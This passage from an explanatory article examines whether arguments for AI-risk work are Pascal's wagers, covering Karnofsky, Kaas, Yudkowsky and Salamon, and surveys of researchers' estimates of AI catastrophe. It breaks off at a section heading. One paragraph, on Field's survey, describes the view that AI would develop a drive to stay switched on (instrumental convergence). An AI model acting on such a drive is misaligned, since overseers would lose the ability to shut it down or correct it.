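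The result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. That assumption is reasonable for a mugger, who can name any number. A careful study of a large project may have a smaller error, and separate lines of evidence reduce it further. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (November 2011) extended the model to charities that donors can examine from several angles. If ten independent estimates of a project's value are all 10, each with an error of 10, the adjusted value is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a single estimate. With a hundred such estimates it reaches 5. Karnofsky used this to explain why he preferred conclusions that several unrelated arguments supported.

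Karnofsky did not expect anyone to run the formula on a real charity. To choose a prior, a donor has to decide what to compare the charity with, and he could not say whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. The choice of prior can greatly change the result. David Barry, a reader, considered a project estimated to save a life for $100 and supposed that it was in the top 5 per cent. The typical project would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent of projects differed in cost by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differed by a factor of 10.

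Amodei was also wary of using his own formula, and wrote that he meant it only to show that literal estimates mislead. In the comments under GiveWell's post, he compared basing decisions on explicit expected values to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. He added that the existential risks he then took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. He thought most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and fairly far off, and he doubted that some of the threats were real.

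### Kaas's reply

Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) is the most detailed answer to Karnofsky's argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for the work and had an interest in the outcome. Kaas began by making Karnofsky's case with a simpler example, in which a donor is considering a centre that hopes to invent "metawidgets". The donor thinks there is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are worthless, a 50% chance that they have a modest use worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that they do something wonderful worth 100. The modest use contributes 0.5 to the expected value, 50 times the 0.01 contributed by the wonderful one.

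An analyst then reports that the value is 100. The analyst gets the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. The report is therefore four times as likely if the value is 100 (a probability of 2/3) as if it is 0 or 1 (a probability of 1/6). The ratio becomes 50 to 4. The donor should raise the expected value of the project from 0.51 to about 0.54, far below the reported 100.

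But three independent reports of 100 would multiply the odds by 64, and the wonderful possibility would then contribute more than the modest one, even though the donor would still think it had less than a 1 per cent chance of being true. So the example supports discounting a weak report, but it also shows that a moderate amount of evidence can make an unlikely possibility the most important one. Kaas added that the evidence need not come from several sources. One observation that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false does as much as two independent ones that are each twice as likely.

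Kaas's first criticism was that donors might count the prior twice. The formula assumes that an estimate is a raw measurement. If the person who made it has already lowered it because most charities disappoint, a donor who lowers it again for the same reason lowers it too much. A raw estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, and a second, mistaken adjustment would shrink that to 0.001. Karnofsky answered that he had never recommended adjusting twice, and Kaas's argument did not depend on this criticism.

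His main criticism was that the normal prior all but rules out large returns before anyone looks at the evidence. Ten standard deviations from the mean, the density of a bell curve is e^−50, or about 10^−22, of its height at the centre. Yudkowsky had raised a related problem in the comments on the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's post. One of the post's charts combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the two curves hardly overlapped. Under those assumptions, an estimate that high should turn up less than once in a trillion attempts. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who saw one should suspect the assumptions rather than average the two numbers to get 5. Another reader replied that the chart only illustrated how the adjustment works.

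There was also evidence that the effectiveness of charities does not follow a bell curve. Kaas quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity spending on lifesaving in rich ones. In a normal distribution, only about one case in tens of thousands lies more than four standard deviations above the mean. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, had agreed in 2011 that estimates should be adjusted, but objected that neither a normal prior nor a log-normal one suited the mugger.

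### What thicker tails change

A log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve, allows much larger differences between projects. Karnofsky had written that his analysis could be extended to this case, and it can, but the results are very different. Suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of ten, both in the prior and in the error, and that someone claims a project is a million times as good as the typical one. The adjustment halves the logarithm of the claim, so the median estimate is a thousand times the typical value. The expected value is about 3,800 times, because very good outcomes pull up the average. A claim of a billion still produces a higher estimate than a claim of a million. For larger claims to count for less, the error would have to grow with them on the logarithmic scale too. Karnofsky replied that he had tried log-normal distributions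 and that the picture hardly changed, but he did not give the figures in that comment.

Kaas then tried a power law, which has even thicker tails. He counted the lives that a project saves per million dollars, set the minimum at 10, and assumed that the chance of exceeding a given figure is inversely proportional to that figure raised to the power of 1.5. On these assumptions, one project in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, which he took as the claim for international aid. One in a million saves at least 100,000, his figure for work on existential risk. The second claim is a thousand times rarer but a hundred times larger, so it needs only about ten times as much evidence to have the same expected value. Kaas also argued that a million-to-one prior is less bad than it sounds, because most of those million charities are not trying to achieve such returns.

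He proposed a test for anyone attracted to a more severe prior. It involves a coin that is fair unless humanity has an astronomical future that people can protect, in which case it always lands heads. Anyone who would change their mind after a few dozen heads in a row cannot have a prior small enough to cancel astronomical stakes. Under Kaas's power law, 30 heads would make up for the improbability of a return a million times the minimum. A normal prior would require about 720 billion heads to make up for a return a million standard deviations above the mean, which is more than anyone would need to be convinced.

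However, the mugger's argument can still succeed if the prior has thick tails. Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the chance of achieving at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does not, making a promise larger never makes it less persuasive. Solomonoff induction, which uses a prior based on the length of computer programs, has this problem. Karnofsky took the mugger's success as a sign that such priors are not sceptical enough. Kaas objected that a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from a preference for the decisions it leads to. His objection is a fair criticism of Karnofsky's normal curve, which Karnofsky had not derived from any data about charities. But Kaas did not establish his own power law from data either.

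### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied in the comments under Kaas's post, and began by agreeing with the title. He had never thought that a Bayesian adjustment defeated the case for every charity working on existential risk, only for those that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument that they could make a difference. He said he would pay $100 for a 1 in N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, if the calculation was well supported. His objection was therefore to the lack of evidence behind an estimate, whereas critics who compare AI risk to Pascal's wager usually object to the small probability itself.

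He also denied that his prior made any particular event nearly impossible. It described how good one action is compared with others, and ordinary good deeds might have enormous consequences too. Someone saved by a charity may go on to help others, who help others in turn, with some small chance of affecting humanity's whole future. Kaas had tried to estimate one such effect, the speed at which richer societies might reach space, and found it tiny. If a life saved for $1,000 did as much for the long-term future as work on existential risk, then $1 million of that work could have at most about one chance in millions of billions of preventing a disaster. But the philosopher Nick Beckstead pointed out that saving lives might also make the world safer. Kaas agreed that the gap between the two kinds of charity would then no longer be astronomical.

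Finally, Karnofsky argued that there is nothing wrong with giving a claim a minute probability, because a single observation can overturn it. If someone generates a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, any particular result has a probability of about 1 in 10^100, yet you believe the number they read out. This is true, and it also helps Kaas, because it means that a low prior does not settle much by itself. You believe the report because a liar would have had no reason to name that number out of so many. A mugger's report is different, because a huge number is just what a liar would choose. To judge an argument about AI risk, we therefore need to know how likely people would have been to make the same argument, and find it as convincing, if the danger were not real, and we can't get that from a formula for the prior.

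### From sceptic to funder

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell, and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises his reasons, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his full account. The most important change was in his view of experts. He had assumed that such an important subject must have experts, and that they probably had strong arguments against MIRI's views which they had not bothered to publish.

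After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risks. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it received much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and saw no researcher use the distinction he had drawn between AI tools and AI agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that AI researchers had no unstated counterarguments.

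Progress in AI also weakened his earlier case. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. The new methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its decisions. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a programme of AI safety research grants, and in 2016 Karnofsky called the field an outstanding opportunity for donors.

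The lack of counterarguments is weaker evidence for the worries about AI than it may seem. It removed a reason to think the worries were mistaken, but researchers who have not thought about a danger cannot say much about how likely it is. Karnofsky concluded that no existing discipline had the relevant expertise. He shared a house with Beckstead and considered whether his social circle had influenced him. He judged this a relatively minor factor.

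Karnofsky links to the 2011 post in his account and does not withdraw it. He still rejected the argument that an infinitesimal probability is enough, which he had decided key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute in Oxford seldom used. He also still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. But he gave up part of the outlook behind the post. In 2011 he had distrusted simple arguments whose conclusions conflicted with common sense, and expected them to fail on inspection. After reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he thought such arguments were often right and deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw. In the formula's terms, he had widened his prior for speculative projects and come to trust the case for work on AI risk more, though he did not describe it that way.

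GiveWell still adjusts rough figures, mostly by correcting the inputs to a calculation instead of its result. For example, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes how staff adjust the effects of vitamin A supplements reported in trials to more plausible levels before estimating what a donation achieves.

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which Amodei leads, and worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that if everyone worried about the risks left the industry, progress would slow only slightly. Wiblin, who interviewed him, said Karnofsky put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remained reckless. The 2011 argument would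 still apply to a donation meant to reduce a risk that high, because the formula adjusts estimates of how much good the donation does, not of how great the danger is.

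## The advocates' reply that the risk was never tiny

Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) gave the reply that many advocates still use, two years before Kruel and Karnofsky published their objections. It describes a lunch conversation in which he remarked that the known laws of physics rule out living for ever, but that physicists could be wrong about them. If an endless future is possible, he said, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake that a person or a species ever made. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager, and Yudkowsky thought the question itself showed a common error.

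He argued that the wager fails because the Christian God is a very complicated hypothesis, and so has a minute probability, and because equally improbable gods would punish the same belief. He did not count the size of the prize as a flaw. But he complained that people had learned to recognise the wager by its large prize, and then assumed that any argument with a large prize must also have a minute probability.

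Yudkowsky often met the Pascal's wager objection in discussions of cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that future technology can revive them. A supporter says that cryonics could add a thousand years to someone's life, and a listener asks whether that is a Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky suspected that the listener reasoned that the payoff was large enough for the argument to work even if the probability were tiny, and then concluded that the probability was tiny and nobody needed to think about it. That conclusion does not follow, because the probability may in fact be large.

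The post's examples are cryonics and physics, and it does not discuss AI risk, but an advocate can give the same reply to a critic who has inferred a tiny probability from the size of the stakes.

Low probability may not be what is wrong with the wager. When LessWrong reposted the essay in 2013, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* objected that the problem is the prize, because a large enough one overwhelms any probability. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2007 with his mugger thought experiment. In the discussion under Kaas's post, he repeated his own view three times in capitals: "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS". A critic answered that Pascal had started from a probability of one half and then noticed that the figure made no difference. Yudkowsky replied that the wager would make far more sense at one half, and that people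 call it a fallacy because Pascal and his successors claimed that it also works at much lower probabilities.

In the same discussion he gave a reason that does not depend on what counts as a low probability. He wrote that it is "logically rude" to argue that a probability can be as small as you like, because doing so makes you "insensitive to the state of reality". On that view, an argument can be Pascalian even at a probability of 10 per cent if its author would still make it at one in a trillion. So it is fair to ask advocates what they would do if they came to believe the danger was remote. Yudkowsky had answered this in a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez. He put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at easily more than 10 per cent, and said that if they were below 1 per cent he would leave AI alone until people had dealt with likelier dangers.

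### Fermi's ten per cent

*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013) is Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the reply. He says that people who stake their lives on winning an enormous prize at odds of 1 in 10,000 nearly always fail, then gives an apparent counterexample. Before anyone had built a nuclear reactor, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said that there was a "remote possibility", by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

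Yudkowsky thought that Fermi's mistake was to put the chance as low as ten per cent, rather than to neglect multiplying a low probability by a high impact. No known physics made a chain reaction unlikely, and Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi had made the number up to suit the role of a sober sceptic. If Fermi had seen Rabi's answer coming, he might as easily have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand.

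The "half-rational" person of the title has learned to ignore tiny probabilities but still has the habits that produce them. One habit is to list everything that must go right for a scenario to happen, as Kruel did with his nine premises, without listing the other ways it could come about. Another is to class Szilard with everyone who has ever thought the fate of the world depended on them, most of whom were cranks. Someone who drives the probability down like this will at least still pay attention to the danger if they then multiply by the enormous stakes, but if they dismiss the probability as small, they will ignore every danger of this kind, including the real ones. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any rule of reasoning that would doom the planet if it were actually in trouble.

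Yudkowsky's historical example is weaker than his argument. A commenter quoted the book from which he had taken the story, in which Fermi's assistant recalls that nothing then known guaranteed that splitting uranium would release neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Fermi's ten per cent may therefore have been an honest estimate. Another commenter brought up commercial fusion power, which has been forecast as thirty years away since the middle of the last century. Yudkowsky chose a case in which the sceptic turned out to be wrong, and we cannot learn from one such case how often sceptics are wrong. His warning against correcting only one of two opposite mistakes is still sound, even if Fermi's estimate was honest.

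A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he regarded 10 per cent as a Pascalian probability. He answered that he usually ignores a one-off chance of 0.1 per cent, and that 10 per cent is far too high to ignore in a major decision, though he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. This standard is stricter than most of his critics asked for, and it meant he could not defend his own career by arguing that even a small chance was enough.

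He ends the post by declaring that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. His practical reason was that humanity faces so many powerful technologies, from engineered organisms to AI, that anyone working on something with a tiny chance of affecting its fate should be able to find something with a larger chance. He had already said in the comments on Kaas's post that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts, because projects with a moderate chance of success would win any fair competition for the same money. This assumes that such projects exist, and he said that if there were none, somebody should start one.

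One reader then asked about a $100 donation. If MIRI has a real chance of reducing the risk, and $100 raises that chance by only a tiny amount, is it wrong to multiply that amount by the good at stake? Yudkowsky said no, and added a clarification to the post. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, he explained, each extra dollar adds very little to the probability of success. It would be a Pascal's wager only if the whole path to a good outcome were very unlikely to work, and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of whether to spend the money elsewhere. He was applying his rule to an organised effort's chance of success, not to each donor's share of that chance.

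The sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, criticises sceptics who dismiss a mugger's claim by giving it an absurdly small probability. If a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, and you give his claim a probability of less than one in a googolplex, you must go on calling him a fraud even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. The post also considers a milder penalty on a claim's probability, which grows in proportion to the number of people the claim says you can affect. Few critics of AI risk had given a probability at all, so it is hard to say how many of them the criticism applies to. But anyone who does dismiss a catastrophe with a probability that small has committed to ignoring whatever evidence comes later.

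### Salamon's eight lives per dollar

When Yudkowsky asked who these believers in Pascal's mugging were supposed to be, a reader sent him a link to a discussion of Anna Salamon's talk on how many lives a dollar could save. Salamon had both opened and closed the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Her closing talk recommended writing down rough estimates before making big decisions, and took AI as the example. A LessWrong post that the talk inspired, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, preserves her four inputs:

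| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI, if nothing else destroys humanity first | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| Humanity manages to build safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason it manages | 30% |

Salamon's inputs multiply to 7.7 per cent, which she gave as 7. This is the chance that current work saves the world, but a blogger who covered the conference for The New Atlantis (2009) reported it as the risk from AI, guessing that she meant a 7 per cent chance of the world ending. The last two inputs have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. The first two give a 64 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody builds safeguards, and allowing for a 40 per cent chance that somebody does lowers it to about 38 per cent. The misreading therefore made her baseline risk look less than a fifth of its size. In her opening talk, *Shaping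 the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that practically any powerful AI would be likely to destroy us unless its makers had designed it specifically not to.

She then multiplied the 7 per cent by the roughly 7 billion people alive, which gives 490 million expected lives. Her slide also mentioned all future generations, but she left them out of the sum, so the result was meant as a minimum. She divided this up and told the audience that half a day of a person's time would save about 800 lives, as would $100 of funding, which is eight lives per dollar. These figures imply that the whole job would cost about $60 million, or take about 600,000 half-days, which is around 1,200 years of full-time work.

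The argument does not need astronomical stakes, and its only tiny probability comes from dividing by the number of dollars at the end, which gives each dollar about one chance in 900 million of saving everyone. Yudkowsky had heard that the talk relied on a probability of 1 in 2,000, and before watching it he promised to disown the argument if it did. He found that it used the 7 per cent instead. He did not fully endorse that figure, and remarked that inputs as moderate as 80 per cent often come from an unconscious wish to sound reasonable. But he thought that people sensibly start internet companies on similar odds.

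The fourth input is the weakest. Current work saves the world only if humanity would be doomed without it. If other researchers would have solved the problem a few years later, the early work made no difference. Yudkowsky thought 30 per cent was arguably too low, because whoever succeeded would probably owe something to MIRI. A critic in the discussion rightly replied that owing something to an organisation is a much weaker condition than being unable to succeed without it.

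Even with much lower inputs, the estimated cost of saving a life remains very low. If all four are halved, a dollar still saves half a life. Setting each at 5 per cent gives a cost of about $1,400 per life, when one of GiveWell's estimates for a charity that hands out mosquito nets was around $1,600. Stronger objections would be that the implied cost of $60 million is wrong or that the money might do harm. The second objection appears in the LessWrong post, whose author thought that a "messy" AI, built by trial and error, was three times as likely as the clean, mathematical kind that the Institute studied. The author worried that discouraging research on messy AI would make things worse if people ended up building it, in which case donations to the Institute could lead to more deaths than they prevented.

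Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and estimates, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes might be high. Critics usually left out this caveat, while her defenders usually left out her next remark, that she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and "the bargain seems robust". She thought the figure might be ten times lower if AI developed more slowly than she assumed, which would still be extraordinary.

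In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute (2011) asked supporters for donations, which a group of backers would match up to $125,000. The appeal did not mention the talk's figure of eight lives per dollar, but people discussing the appeal on LessWrong did. One prospective donor, Peter Wildeford, called the figure "an awful, awful lot" and said if it was true he would be giving his money to the Institute. Another commenter thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

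In September 2013 Kruel published the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and attributed it to Salamon. The wording was not hers, since she had said "funding" without naming MIRI at that point. But the arithmetic was correct, and The New Atlantis reported that she had ended by asking people to fund the Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had answered Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* the year before, complained that Kruel had stripped the figure of its context. He also said he definitely disagreed with Salamon that the figure was robust. Salamon came to agree with him. She wrote that the question had come to seem more complicated to her since 2009, and that her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower, though still high.

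### Who argued from tiny probabilities

Salamon was not the only person doing such sums. After a "rationality minicamp", one participant described a model in which a single researcher, chosen at random, builds the first advanced AI, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent, and supposes that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would win over 30 per cent of researchers:

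- reduction in risk per dollar: (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10^−9
- expected lives saved per dollar: 3 × 10^−9 × 7 billion = 21

The post gives the figure as "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten, and its author was suspicious even of that answer. The baseline is not tiny, and the stakes include only people now alive. The price is hard to believe, because in the model anyone could cut the risk of human extinction by three percentage points for $10 million. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that persuading a researcher to worry is cheap and does not teach them how to build a safe AI. He added that if they gave up instead, the next researcher in line would go ahead. Another commenter stressed that the Institute did not advocate the model.

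So the people closest to the Institute put the danger at 10 per cent or well above it, and Yudkowsky, their most prominent writer, repeatedly and publicly disowned arguments from tiny probabilities. But when he asked who made such arguments, some people did. Bostrom had published his figure of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point that same year. Karnofsky had met supporters who thought a tiny chance of success was enough, and Matthews would later meet more of them at Google. One later advocate, defending some estimates on LessWrong, supposed that a billion people working for a million years would lower the risk by only one part in a trillion, which gives each minute of work roughly one chance in 10^32 of making the difference. The advocate calculated that, on moderate assumptions about the size of the future, a minute of work would still save 10^18 lives, and concluded that extra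 pessimism did not change much, which is the kind of insensitivity to reality that Yudkowsky had called rude.

The objection is fair to raise against all of these people, but it fails against Yudkowsky and Salamon because its first premise is that the probability is tiny, and neither of them claimed that. A critic who thinks the probability is tiny has to show that their estimates are wrong. Karnofsky's complaint about rough figures is a much stronger objection to Salamon's estimate of eight lives than any comparison with Pascal.

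Yudkowsky is more open to criticism on the stakes. He called Salamon's 7 billion "a stupidly low number" because, in his view, existential risk outranks every other cause on the strength of future galaxies, not the people alive today. He combined a large probability with astronomical stakes, and used the stakes to decide which cause came first. This is not a Pascal's wager by his definition, but a reader who distrusts calculations involving galaxies has not misunderstood him.

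The same dispute now arises over other subjects. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* is by a blogger who argued on LessWrong that insects deserve concern even if one is only 10 per cent confident that they can feel. Many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. The blogger complains, as Yudkowsky did in 2009, that people hear a large number and stop listening. But the blogger also thinks it is definitely a mistake to ignore small probabilities, and Yudkowsky disagrees.

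Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* restates the original wager as a choice between tedious hours in church and a Sunday morning on TikTok. Brennan also admits that some "very silly people" really did use Pascalian reasoning about the far future, a possibility Yudkowsky had brushed aside by asking "Who?" A defender who grants this doesn't have to insist that Matthews misheard anyone at Google, and can go straight to how likely the catastrophe is.

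## How likely researchers say an AI catastrophe is

In most surveys of machine learning researchers since 2016, the median respondent has given about a 5 per cent chance of AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some prominent researchers give much higher figures, and a few say the risk is close to zero. All of these figures are people's estimates, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Even so, a critic who calls the probability tiny disagrees with most of the researchers who have answered the question.

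### Surveys from 2012 to 2019

AI researchers were discussing the danger long before anyone compared it to Pascal's wager. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists and included a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

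Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Michie's poll and report their own. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two Oxford conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31 per cent) replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

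The mean probability for existential catastrophe was 18 per cent, and Müller and Bostrom gave no median for this question. The mean differed widely between groups. It was 24 per cent among people from the Oxford conferences and 18 per cent among those from the philosophy conference, but only 8 per cent among the most-cited authors and 6 per cent among the Greek researchers. Two thirds of the replies came from participants in the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The better figure for mainstream AI researchers is therefore 6 to 8 per cent, though it comes from only 55 replies. Some people also refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

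In 2016 Katja Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues wrote to the researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before, rather than to a hand-picked group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people replied, or 21 per cent. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic. The survey defined advanced AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked about the same range of long-run effects. The median probability was 5 per cent for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and 20 per cent for "extremely good". Both surveys told respondents to assume that advanced AI would exist, so anyone who doubted that would give a lower figure for the overall risk.

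A different team surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019, and 524 of 2,652 replied. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent, or one in fifty (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). That is the lowest median in any of these surveys of machine learning researchers.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

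Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022, and 738 people took part, about 17 per cent of those she contacted. In October 2023 she widened it from two publication venues to six and wrote to around 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. An earlier version of the paper on these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), sets out the questions. Respondents again divided 100 per cent probability among the five long-run effects of advanced AI. To find out what they meant by "extremely bad", Grace also asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or an equally permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. Some people instead received a version that named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and in 2023 others received one that covered only the next 100 years.

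| Survey | Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2022 | Extinction or similar, from loss of control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Extinction or similar, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
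| 2023 | Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. When asked about extremely bad outcomes in 2023, one in ten respondents answered 25 per cent or more, while about 42 per cent answered less than 5 per cent. Readers who want to give every researcher's opinion equal weight have a reason to use the mean, but those who suspect that a few people answered carelessly will prefer the median, because extreme answers hardly affect it.

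The wording also made a difference. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent among people asked about loss of control and 5 per cent among those asked the broader question. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the gap suggests that the difference between 5 and 10 per cent doesn't mean much.

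Critics have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who had no obvious reason to take the survey out of concern about AI. These points do not show what the 85 per cent who did not reply believe, but they make it hard to attribute the figure to worried researchers being more likely to take part.

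A more serious limitation, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that respondents may not have been thinking of everyone dying. The questions combine extinction with other outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, and some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their written comments. Reporting the result as "a 5 per cent risk of extinction" therefore overstates what the survey found.

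A 5 per cent estimate is compatible with optimism about AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. A 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, cited by Grace and colleagues, found that 72 per cent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would lead and 17 per cent were pessimistic. Experienced general forecasters were much less worried. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent.

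### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon", so the 2023 figures remain the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 AI models' answers to the extinction question with those of Grace's 1,321 researchers. The models' figure of 10 per cent is not independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written, including about AI risk.

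Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that he emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and that 111 (10 per cent) replied. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements and were not asked for a probability. Some 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent and often hears it put at 50 per cent.

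Field found two clusters of opinion. Some people saw future AI as a tool that its users could switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Those in the first cluster tended to know less about safety research. Of all participants, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than disagreement with them.

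His data do not establish that. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was weak (0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and people who consider the danger absurd have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Field also had each participant read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and none of the warnings clearly changed people's minds. The AI Impacts finding also fits poorly with his explanation, since people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

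Newer studies often set a lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants reconsider their answers. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a severe cyberattack might cost that much without threatening humanity's survival. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts and forecasters considered the chance of AI directly causing a disaster that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, a far higher threshold but still well short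 of extinction.

Estimates depend on who is asked as well as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of Grace's extinction question before the event began. Their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The altered wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be more worried about it than most.

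### Whether the numbers rose

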